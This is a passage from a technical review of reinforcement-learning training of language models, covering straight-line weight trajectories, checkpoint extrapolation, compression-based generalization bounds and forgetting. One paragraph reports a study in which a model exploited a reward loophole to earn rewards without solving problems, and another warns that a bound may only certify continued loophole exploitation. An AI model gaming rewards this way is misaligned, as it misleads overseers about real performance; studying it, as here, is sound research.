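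The model's outputs also changed roughly linearly during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues had the base model write 64 solutions to each problem from a mathematics competition, then tracked the log-probability that later checkpoints assigned to each token in these fixed texts. The median R² of a straight-line fit was 0.73 to 0.84 for reinforcement learning and 0.34 for SFT. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while tokens in routine calculations barely changed. The tokens that changed most also tended to change most linearly.

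A number that moves up and down at random, with no trend, has an average R² of about 0.44, close to the SFT result for weights. Reinforcement learning paths are clearly straighter than that. However, a path can bend a lot and still pass the threshold of 0.7 that Wang and colleagues use for strong linearity. For example, a weight that covers 99% of the distance to its final value along an exponential curve has an R² of 0.74.

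A straight path also doesn't imply that the linearized model is accurate. If both weights of the two-weight model rise steadily from 1 to 2, a line fits the output with an R² of 0.99, even though the gradient doubles.

To forecast the weights at a later step t′, Wang and colleagues extended the line through two checkpoints:

W(t′) = W(t₀) + β(W(t₁) − W(t₀)), where β = (t′ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀).

Extrapolating from steps 0 and 300 improved accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, up to about step 900, where β is 3. Accuracy then fell because a larger β also magnifies errors in the estimated slope. Alternating 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps avoided much of this problem. With this method, the model needed only 180 real steps to reach an accuracy that took 1,100 steps of ordinary training.

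Raising the learning rate doesn't work as well. The gradient at a single step has a correlation below 0.03 with the long-run direction, so larger steps mostly amplify noise.

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the model's raw scores for each token, without changing any weights. This method averaged 46.7% on four mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for standard training. They suggest that it avoids some of the damage reinforcement learning can do late in a run.

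### Noisy rewards or small updates

Wang and colleagues tested four explanations for the straight paths.

1. **Small changes.** Perhaps the paths look straight only because the weights barely move. But weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold cut AIME accuracy from 42% to 32%, yet the median R² was still 0.835.
2. **The training algorithm.** AdamW averages recent gradients, which might smooth the path. With plain gradient descent, the median was still 0.81.
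3. **Earlier fine-tuning.** SFT before reinforcement learning might leave the model in an unusually flat region. But a run that started directly from the pretrained Qwen3-8B had a median of 0.868.
4. **Noisy rewards.** A right-or-wrong reward gives the same credit to every token in an answer, including mistakes in an answer that turns out to be correct. Wang and colleagues think that only frequent patterns survive the averaging of such rewards, which keeps the direction stable. Making the rewards less noisy would have taken too much computation, so they added noise to SFT instead, by reversing the sign of the loss on random tokens. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582. Reversing it for whole sequences, cut off at random points, gave 0.568. Too much noise lowered R² again.

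They conclude that noise is a key cause and that small updates are not the main one. The last test suggests that noise can straighten a path, but it closed only about half the gap in linearity between SFT and the least linear reinforcement learning run. Reversing signs also weakens the average gradient, which slows learning. This may explain some of the straightening, because the early part of a learning curve is usually straighter than the whole.

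Besides its noise, the SFT run differed from the others in using a different base model, easier problems and a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times higher than in most of the reinforcement learning runs. Training the same base model with SFT at a learning rate of 0.000001 would show whether small updates are enough to produce straight paths.

The theorem that Wang and colleagues offer in support of their account gives small updates a larger role. Let v be the average gradient of the log-probability of the base model's successful answers. Let p be the current success rate, and let s = √(p(1 − p)). The theorem says that the gradient in GRPO is approximately (p/s)v, with an error of at most

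(1/s)(‖K‖ + 2κ)‖Δθ‖ + (2CL/s)‖Δθ‖².

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the distance moved, κ measures how quickly the gradients change, K measures how much they vary among successful answers, C reflects curvature, and L is the largest gradient at the start. Since v is fixed, the path is nearly straight as long as the error is small.

The proof assumes the lazy regime, and its error bound grows with distance. Random noise in individual steps doesn't tighten the bound, because the theorem describes the average gradient, which that noise doesn't change. More variety among successful answers loosens the bound.

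A one-parameter model shows how the error can build up. Suppose the parameter sets the success rate through a logistic curve, and the success rate starts at 20%. Then v is 0.8, and the theorem's estimate of the gradient is 0.4, which is exact. When the success rate reaches 80%, the true gradient is again 0.4, but the estimate is 1.6. The approximation can therefore be poor when training greatly improves the model, even if the direction stays the same.

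The theorem and the tests are compatible because they use different senses of "small". The first test measured percentage changes in individual weights, whereas the lazy regime depends on the length of the whole update and on curvature. A weight of 0.0001 changes by 5% after five steps of 0.000001, so many weights can change by that much while the gradients barely change. Wang and colleagues' measurements support this, since the first-order effects of the changes in weights and inputs accounted for almost all of the change in output in a representative layer. The tests don't rule out the possibility that small updates keep the average gradient pointing in the same direction while noise filters out rarer patterns.

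### RELEX and the difference between scores and weights

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use "rank-1" in a different sense. They collect the updates to a weight matrix from all the early checkpoints and find the single direction that best accounts for them. This direction is a matrix of the same size as the weight matrix, and it can have full rank. Their method, RELEX, measures how far each checkpoint has moved in that direction, fits a line to these distances and extends the line.

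The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Both forecasting methods used the first 15% to 20% of a 500-step run.

| Model | Base model | AlphaRL | RELEX | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 26.3% | 30.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.2% | 36.6% | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 30.8% | 41.5% | 46.2% | 47.1% |

Longer forecasts were less reliable. Using the first 50 steps of the Qwen3-8B run, RELEX predicted a model for step 500 that scored 84.7% on the MATH benchmark, but its model for step 1,000 scored 22.7%, below the base model's 73.9%. Using the first 125 steps raised the step-1,000 score to 85.6%. But for Qwen3-4B, the same change lowered the step-1,000 score from 78.3% to 50.9%. Developers would therefore need to check the forecasts for each model.

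The predicted weights differ from the trained ones even when the scores match. Wei and colleagues used the first 75 training steps of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to predict the update at step 500, then compared it with the real one. The predicted update was 2.7 times as long, and the cosine of the angle between the two was 0.35 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). If we treat these averages as describing a single update, the prediction moved about 95% of the real update's length in the right direction, but also about 2.5 times that length sideways. This makes it a less accurate forecast of the weights than predicting no change.

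A completely random path would produce similar figures. Suppose every training step moved the weights in a new random direction:

- One direction would still account for about 84% of the variance within the top five. Wei and colleagues found 81.4% in a representative matrix.
- Distance along that direction would fit a line with an R² of about 0.96. They found more than 0.98 for most matrices.
- Extending the line from step 75 to step 500 would give an update about 2.5 times too long, with a cosine of 0.35.

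Random steps would not raise accuracy on MATH from 48% to 72%, as RELEX did, so the real training path must contain a useful trend. But most of the movement may be noise that has little effect on performance in mathematics. That would explain how a poor forecast of the weights can still give a good forecast of the scores.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested linear forecasts of the weights more directly in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*. They fitted lines to the top components of the updates at ten checkpoints and used the lines to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² was negative, meaning that the line predicted the later values less accurately than their average would have. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' high R² values, because a line can fit past data well and still predict future data badly. Chen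 and colleagues instead trained a predictor that allows for curved paths, and reduced training time by about 37.5%. Wei and colleagues, however, found no consistent advantage in using a neural network instead of a line.

### Beyond mathematics scores

Ye and colleagues studied what the top component leaves out. They trained a Qwen model on number puzzles and a Llama model on school-level word problems, and every ten steps they replaced the accumulated update with its enlarged top component and continued from there. Rewards during training were clearly lower than in ordinary runs, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. They call this implicit reward overfitting, because the rest of the update seems to raise rewards on the training problems without helping much on new ones.

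Alternatively, the disruption from replacing the update every ten steps could lower the model's training rewards even if ordinary training doesn't overfit. Scoring the final models on training and test problems under identical conditions would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Keeping only the top component also affected other abilities. Doing this once, after training, lowered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 86.6% to 82.2% on a safety benchmark and from 53.4% to 46.7% on an instruction-following benchmark. Most of the other models got worse too, but one that had also been through SFT improved sharply on safety. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker components preserve these abilities.

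But the base models lack those components too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the base model for one of the trained models, scored 78.3% on the safety benchmark, compared with 73.2% for the version with only the top component. If it is the base model, the enlarged top component itself lowers the safety score. Either way, a method that keeps only this component can preserve mathematics scores while changing behavior that developers care about.

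Paths can also turn partway through a run. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn rewards without solving them. They compared the top output directions of the updates at steps 20 and 80. The average similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run. It was about 0.2 lower when the model exploited the loophole, and below 0.1 in some layers. By the end of the second pass through the data, that model's reward was zero on tests without the loophole.

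Deng and colleagues then restricted each gradient to directions found in a short supervised run on clean data, and this reward stayed above 0.5. The study is preliminary and covers only one small model, but it suggests that a forecast made before a model discovers a loophole could miss the resulting change in behavior.

AlphaRL, RELEX and the extrapolations by Wang and colleagues all need early checkpoints from the run they forecast, so they cannot predict a model's behavior from its training data before training begins. The evidence also comes mostly from mathematics and code, and the patterns may differ elsewhere. In robot-control models, *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found updates with an effective rank of 6 to 30 in one type of module, but high-rank updates in the attention and MLP layers.

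Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests a way to forecast the training update without doing any training. The vector v depends only on the base model, the problems and the reward check, so researchers could estimate it by averaging gradients over the base model's own correct answers. They could then test the theory directly by comparing v with the update that training produces, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

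## Generalization bounds from short descriptions of the update

AlphaRL and RELEX forecast a model's score by extrapolating from the early part of its training run. Learning theory instead bounds how far a model's accuracy on new prompts can fall below its accuracy on the training prompts. One such bound for reinforcement learning depends on the number of bits needed to describe the update, not on distance, rank or curvature.

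### Why a short description limits overfitting

A model overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new examples of the same kind, for instance because it has memorized answers. A generalization bound is an upper limit on this gap that holds with a stated probability. A bound is vacuous if it rules nothing out, such as an upper limit above 100% on a classifier's error (*Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, 2025). Many classical bounds grow with the number of weights, so they are vacuous for language models.

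If someone chooses an update before seeing any of the m training prompts, its accuracy on those prompts is an ordinary sample average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average exceeds the true accuracy by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). With 10,000 prompts and a gap of 0.05, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻²².

This reasoning fails after training because the prompts were used to select the update, and the best of many candidates can score well by luck. A model that guesses the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, but among 1,000 such models, about 21 will do so on average. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible updates of 300 bits, so with m training prompts, the chance that any update's training accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by t or more is at most 2³⁰⁰ · exp(−2mt²). With 10,000 prompts, this bound falls to 5% when t is about 0.10. We can therefore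 be 95% confident that, whichever update training selects, its true accuracy is no more than about 10 percentage points below its training accuracy. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, and at this gap about 35 more prompts are needed to keep the bound the same.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") refine the count with a prior, a set of weights that researchers assign to the possible updates before seeing the training data. An update with more weight gets a smaller penalty. Compression bounds use a prior that halves an update's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. Nobody can compute the shortest description in general, but it is no longer than any compressed file that reproduces the update, so researchers use the file's size instead.

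### Compression bounds before reinforcement learning

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied this idea to networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It bounded the error rate at 96.5%, barely better than the 99.9% expected from guessing. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtained tighter bounds by training a short list of numbers, as in the research on intrinsic dimension, and rounding each to one of a few values. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they guaranteed an error of at most 58.2% for a network trained from random weights and 35.1% for one pretrained on other images. When they shuffled the labels to remove any pattern, a network that fit the data needed a description longer than the data itself, and the bound became vacuous.

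Such bounds suit post-training because the description starts from θ0, so it needs no bits for what the base model has already learned. But as Lotfi and colleagues point out, the bound then constrains only the fine-tuning step, not the pretraining that produced θ0.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2023) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for language model pretraining. Its bound counts whole documents as examples because the words in a document depend on one another. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) states that the method needs more than 100-fold compression, which severely degrades the model.

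Finzi and colleagues avoided the extreme compression by bounding the loss on each token given the actual text before it. They acknowledge that bounding the quality of generated text may be more relevant. A bound for RLVR has to cover generated text, because the reward depends on a whole generated answer.

### A bound for sampled answers

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu, Alur and Kang, gives such a bound. The main difficulty is that a model samples its answers, so its score on a prompt depends partly on luck, and there are too many possible answers to compute its average score exactly.

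Zhu, Alur and Kang deal with this by treating the luck as noise drawn in advance. Software normally converts a model's raw scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. It could instead draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each token, add it to that token's score, and pick the token with the highest total. (If the sampling temperature isn't 1, it first divides the scores by the temperature.) Both procedures give every token the same chance. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, their scores differ by about 2.2. The less likely token is picked when its noise exceeds the other's by more than that, which happens 10% of the time.

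The noise has the same distribution whatever the model's weights are, and once the noise is fixed, the prompt and the update determine the answer. The noise can therefore be treated like the randomly drawn prompts, and the counting argument applies to both.

Take m training prompts, n sampled answers to each, and a reward between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible update satisfies

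true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)],

where C is the update's compressed size in bits. The 2 ln C term pays for marking where the description ends. The 1/√n term comes from the luck of sampling and becomes negligible with many answers per prompt.

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with many answers to each, and the confidence is 95%, so δ is 0.05. For an update of 300 bits, the three terms in the numerator are 207.9, 11.4 and 3.7. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.0112, and the square root of that, which is the penalty, is about 0.11. A model that scores 80% on its training prompts would then have a true accuracy of at least 69%. For an update of 320,000 bits, the penalty is about 3.3, and the lower bound on accuracy would be −253%, which is uninformative because accuracy can't be negative.

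The table gives the penalty for other cases.

| Size of update | 10,000 prompts | 500,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 bits | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| 8,000 bits | 0.53 | 0.075 |
| 320,000 bits | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 3 million bits | 10.2 | 1.4 |

The rewards in Thinking Machines' run on about 10,000 problems could carry at most 320,000 bits, and that limit is far too high to give a useful generalization bound. The reward bits also aren't a valid description of the update, because rebuilding the update from them would require replaying the run with the training prompts, and the theorem doesn't allow a description to rely on those prompts.

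The 13-parameter update that Morris and colleagues trained takes up 208 bits. If its 91% accuracy on GSM8K also held on the roughly 7,500 training problems, the theorem would guarantee an accuracy of about 81%, which is above the base model's 76%.

### Fitting the update into a kilobyte

With 500,000 prompts, a penalty of 0.1 allows about 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. In a blog post about their work, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Zhu, Alur and Kang note that a budget of a few kilobytes is more than 500 times smaller than a rank-1 adapter for their base model, Qwen3.5-4B. Reinforcement learning works less well with so few parameters, but the theorem places no conditions on how developers find the update, so they can search with a large adapter as long as the final one is small. The method has three stages.

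1. **Reinforcement learning.** A "teacher", the base model with a rank-64 adapter, learns from rewards in the usual way.
2. **Distillation.** A "student", the same base model with a TinyLoRA adapter, writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The adapter has 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total.
3. **Quantization.** Each of these numbers is rounded to one of five values, and a standard code compresses the resulting list.

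In two of the four domains, more than 80% of the numbers round to the same value near zero, so the list compresses to less than one bit per number. The description also includes 80 bits for the five values themselves and 4 bits to record how many values the researchers chose to use after trying ten options.

The domains were mathematics, programming, general knowledge (including medicine and law) and Text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries). Zhu, Alur and Kang measured accuracy by having each student generate 64 answers to each of 4,096 randomly chosen prompts. Using a sample instead of the whole dataset adds 2.2 percentage points to the penalty. The last column of the table applies their formula, including this addition, to the reported sizes.

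| Domain | Prompts in dataset | Size of update | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracies are therefore within 6 to 11 points of the measured ones and exceed the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the small adapter directly with rewards instead of by distillation lowered the bound by about 15% on average. Replacing TinyLoRA with a rank-1 adapter made the bound vacuous at every level of rounding.

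### How much the short description contributes

This supports the idea that small updates are easier to theorize about, and it needs no linear approximation. With a fixed 3 bits per number, the student's update takes 12,036 bits whatever happens in training. Before a run on the mathematics dataset begins, developers can therefore be 95% confident that true accuracy will be no more than 13 points below measured accuracy. They won't know the measured accuracy until training ends.

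In these experiments, however, the short description contributed less than the results suggest. The final teacher and student each trained for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step. Together they used at most 25,600 prompts, less than 6% of the smallest dataset. Most of the prompts used to measure accuracy were therefore new to the model, so overfitting could hardly have affected the scores. Applying the theorem to a dataset of 25,600 prompts would raise the penalties to between 27 and 39 points.

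With this much data, an ordinary test gives a stronger guarantee. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) describe bounds based on held-out test examples as the standard for larger datasets. If developers choose a model without looking at the test examples, the bound has to cover only that model, so the length of its description doesn't matter. A test on 4,096 unused prompts, with 64 answers to each, would have a penalty of about 2.4 points. The same method would also work for the teacher. PAC-Bayes bounds are more attractive when data are so scarce that holding some back would harm training. Even in Foong and colleagues' experiments with very small datasets, though, the sharpest test-based bounds gave better guarantees.

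A compression bound could still help explain why a model generalizes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, question this for the image networks that Lotfi and colleagues studied in 2022. They found that the description length hardly changed as the training set grew, even though the amount to learn from the data did. The compressed networks also made many errors on their own training images, which large networks usually don't, and these errors accounted for much of the bound. Zhang and Louis argue that such a bound reflects the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalizes. Similar doubts apply to the RLVR bound, since the adapter's design capped the size of the update before training began.

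The theorem also assumes that the base model is independent of the training prompts. Several of the datasets contain public questions that are years older than Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026. If pretraining included some of these questions with their answers, the model's accuracy on them would partly reflect memorization. The memorized answers would add no bits to the description of the update, because they are stored in θ0, and the guarantee would not hold for new questions. This is a serious concern because there is evidence that an earlier Qwen model could reconstruct benchmark problems. A test on held-out prompts from the same datasets would have the same weakness.

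### Which model, behavior and prompts the bound covers

The bound applies to the compressed student, not to the teacher trained with reinforcement learning. The teacher is more accurate, but it may also have memorized things that the student did not learn. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues left open whether a bound on a compressed model could be extended to the original. Comparing the two models' final answers on fresh prompts could help, because their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of answers on which they disagree. But this would be a separate test, and its result would not follow from the update's size. It is also unknown whether such short updates can preserve most of the gains from reinforcement learning in models much larger than 4 billion parameters.

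The guarantee covers only the average score from the automatic check. On Text-to-SQL, the base model scored about 5%, and the bound for the student is more than 50 points higher. But the check accepts only answers in a strict format, so some of this improvement may come from learning the format. If a check has a loophole, a high guaranteed score may only mean that the model will keep exploiting it on new prompts. An average also hides rare failures, since a model that fails on every prompt of a kind that makes up 0.1% of the distribution loses at most 0.1 points.

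The bound covers only behavior that the check scores, so it doesn't limit changes in other behavior, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. Even an update with a short description can cause such changes, as when rescaling a single component ruined a small model's German.

The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so it can be narrower than it seems. The Text-to-SQL dataset has about 2.5 million questions but only 16,583 databases, which is about 150 questions per database. The guarantee is therefore most convincing for new questions about those databases, but a company would want to know how the model handles its own databases.

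Zhu, Alur and Kang do extend their result to other distributions, but the extension requires m′ prompts from the new distribution and a way to score the answers. With n′ answers to each prompt, the penalty becomes

(1 + 1/√n′) · √[ln(2/δ) / (2m′)].

The formula no longer includes C, the size of the update, because developers must choose the model without using the new prompts, which again leaves only one candidate. The penalty would be the same for an update of 300 bits or 300 gigabytes, and the calculation doesn't use the model's performance on the original training prompts, so the extension is an ordinary test with a margin of error.

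Scored samples are necessary unless we make further assumptions about how the two distributions are related. Two updates could produce models that give identical answers on every prompt like those in training, while only one of the models answers a new kind of prompt correctly. Both updates could have short descriptions, because an exception such as "unless the question is in French" may take few bits to specify. No amount of data from the original distribution could distinguish them.

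Zhu, Alur and Kang used the extension to test each student on the other three domains. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. It was 25.9 points higher when the student trained on mathematics was tested on general knowledge, but 4.0 points lower when the student trained on Text-to-SQL was tested on mathematics. The two students' updates were almost the same size, at 7,726 and 7,987 bits.

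## Weight change and output change as predictors of forgetting

Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. Generalization bounds don't cover forgetting, because they concern the task used for training. If small updates have predictable effects, researchers should be able to predict how much a model has forgotten from how much its weights or outputs have changed. So far, output change has been the better predictor, but the strongest evidence comes from a very small image classifier.

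### Forward KL divergence

Suppose a base model answers "yes" with probability 90% and "no" with probability 10%, and fine-tuning changes these to 99% and 1%. Forward KL divergence is the average, over the base model's answers, of the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.144.

Reverse KL, which KL penalties in reinforcement learning usually limit, averages the opposite log-ratio over the new model's answers. In this example it is 0.071. If fine-tuning instead cuts the probability of "no" to 0.01%, forward KL rises to about 0.60 but reverse KL only to 0.105. Forward KL rises much more when a model stops giving an answer it used to give occasionally.

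Weight changes of equal length can produce very different KL divergences. Suppose the gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" depends on two weights through 10a + 0.1b, and the model starts with 90% probability on "yes" and 10% on "no". Raising a by 0.1 widens the gap by 1 and gives a forward KL of about 0.035. Raising b by the same amount gives about 0.0000045, more than 7,000 times smaller.

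This fits the second-order approximation given earlier for short updates, ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to forgetting by defining the Fisher matrix F on an old task's inputs. Because F depends on the inputs, the same update can change a model's outputs very little on one task and greatly on another.

### Testing predictors on a toy task

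Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. They measured forgetting with six benchmarks unrelated to that task, covering abilities such as common sense and programming. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. The two methods used overlapping ranges of learning rates, so this comparison avoids the thousandfold difference in learning rate that complicates Wang and colleagues' comparison of training paths.

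Finding the cause took many more runs than the researchers could do with language models, so they used a three-layer network. They pretrained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. On the digit task, any digit with the same parity as the one pictured counted as correct, so "0" and "8" were both correct for a picture of a 4. Many different output distributions can therefore solve the task perfectly, just as many different texts can correctly answer a prompt.

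They fitted a quadratic curve relating forgetting to each possible predictor, using about 500 trained models and checkpoints per method. Every figure in the table comes from this toy task. The output measures use the new task's images.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
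| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, strength of largest singular direction | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |

The rank and sparsity of the updates did not help predict forgetting, because every method produced full-rank updates and the sparsity disappeared in 32-bit training. Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, so the direction of the KL matters much less than the choice between KL and weight change.

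The Fisher-weighted measure's modest fit is surprising. The measure used the sensitivity of the old task's outputs to weight changes, so for small updates it should track the output change that causes forgetting. The updates may have been too large for the second-order formula, or the researchers may have simplified the Fisher matrix, for instance by keeping only its diagonal, which ignores how changes to different weights combine.

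In the language models, a quadratic fit between forward KL and forgetting had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates, noting that the errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares quadratic fit average zero, so a zero average doesn't show that noise is responsible. They also give no language-model figures for weight change, so the size of KL's advantage over weight change in these models is unknown.

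### Why on-policy training stays close

To test whether KL causes the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues built an "oracle" version of SFT for the toy task. For each image, they calculated the perfectly accurate output distribution closest in KL to the base model's, and drew the training labels from it. If the base model, shown a 4, put 60% probability on "4", 20% on "8" and 20% on odd digits, the labels would be "4" three quarters of the time and "8" one quarter. Ordinary SFT might instead label every even digit "0".

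Oracle SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little as reinforcement learning itself. The distribution the model learns therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. However, labels close to the model's existing outputs probably also require smaller weight changes, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of KL.

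Reinforcement learning approaches the same kind of solution without an oracle. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling answers from a model and keeping only the correct ones gives the distribution with the smallest reverse KL from that model among all perfectly accurate distributions. If the model succeeds with probability p, this reverse KL is −ln p, which is 0.22 at a success rate of 80% and 4.6 at 1%. They also prove that policy gradient training converges to the closest perfectly accurate distribution the model can represent, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks generally don't satisfy.

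An experiment on the chemistry questions supports the claim that on-policy data is important. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that penalized wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT.

The theorem explains why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model, but not why staying close prevents forgetting. It also concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor was forward KL, which is infinite if the new model never gives a wrong answer that the base model sometimes gave. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a theoretical paper on self-distillation, also assumes the link between KL and forgetting.

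### A looser relation in language models

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles with SFT raised its accuracy on them by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. Training it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks.

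They then measured forward KL for two smaller models on 100 examples from each new task. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each cell shows the KL, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| New task | SFT on its own correct answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
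| General knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Across all 18 trained models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which gives a straight-line fit an R² of 0.27. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.71 for a quadratic, and a straight line is poorly suited to KL values that range from 0.4 to over 1,000. But using the logarithm of KL raises the correlation only to about 0.62.

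GRPO always had the lowest KL and forgot the least. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the model with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons. KL also predicts forgetting poorly across tasks. In the table, GRPO on puzzles had a KL of 34.9 and lost less than one point, while SFT on general knowledge had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points. A threshold for acceptable KL on one task could therefore mislead on another.

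The base model's own correct answers are samples from the closest distribution in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, yet SFT on them often caused severe forgetting. This may be because repeated training on a fixed set of samples pushes a model well past the distribution they came from. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data avoided most of the forgetting. We therefore can't predict that a trained model will stay close to the base model's outputs just because its training data were close to them.

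*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the relation between KL and forgetting in models that learned new facts from documents. On synthetic news, KL's correlations with forgetting in instruction following and mathematics ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation comes from only six runs and would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so these results neither confirm nor refute the relation.

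They had more success predicting which abilities would suffer. Across seven benchmarks, the gain from the original post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and at 0.56 in a fourth. Fine-tuning on documents seemed to push the models back toward their pretrained behavior. A model's training history may thus help predict what it forgets, although abilities that gained little also had less to lose.

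### KL on the old tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task is the wrong quantity. Forgetting happens on old tasks, and the two KL values need not agree unless the tasks are similar. They prove that the average score on an old task can't change by more than

B√(HD/2),

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average forward KL per token on that task, measured along the old model's answers. For a right-or-wrong score and answers of 200 tokens, a D of 0.0001 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. If D is 0.01, the limit is 100 points and the bound is vacuous.

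In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model was trained on five tasks in sequence, ranging from medical questions to financial charts. With GRPO, accuracy averaged 59.3% right after training on each task but 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. So reinforcement learning does cause forgetting when the tasks are varied and unfamiliar enough. Penalizing KL divergence on the current task raised GRPO's final accuracy to 52.2%, but did not improve results consistently across model sizes.

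Luo and colleagues instead penalized changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. Final accuracy reached 67.3%, compared with 56.2% when they protected the same number of randomly chosen weights. Knowing which weights an old task depends on can therefore be very useful, even though the total size of the weight change predicts little.

### Single weights that ruin a model

In some models, changing one weight can destroy nearly all ability. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, reset one weight of LLaMA2-13B to 1, its value before pretraining. The weight rescales one feature in an early layer. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 5.865 to 83,224, worse than guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens. Multiplying the weight by 10 gave a perplexity of 4,363. Doing the same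 to two other weights in that layer had almost no effect.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, studied weights that produce unusually large activations. Setting one to six of these "super weights" to zero ruined the text predictions of five models. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight cut accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Zeroing the two largest weights in five other models had no effect, but the researchers chose these weights only by size, so those models may still have super weights.

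Zeroing the two super weights in OLMo-1B moves the model only a small distance, at most 1.2, because its largest weights are about 0.83. Cai and colleagues' SFT updates had an average length of 10.75 in a larger model, which still worked after training.

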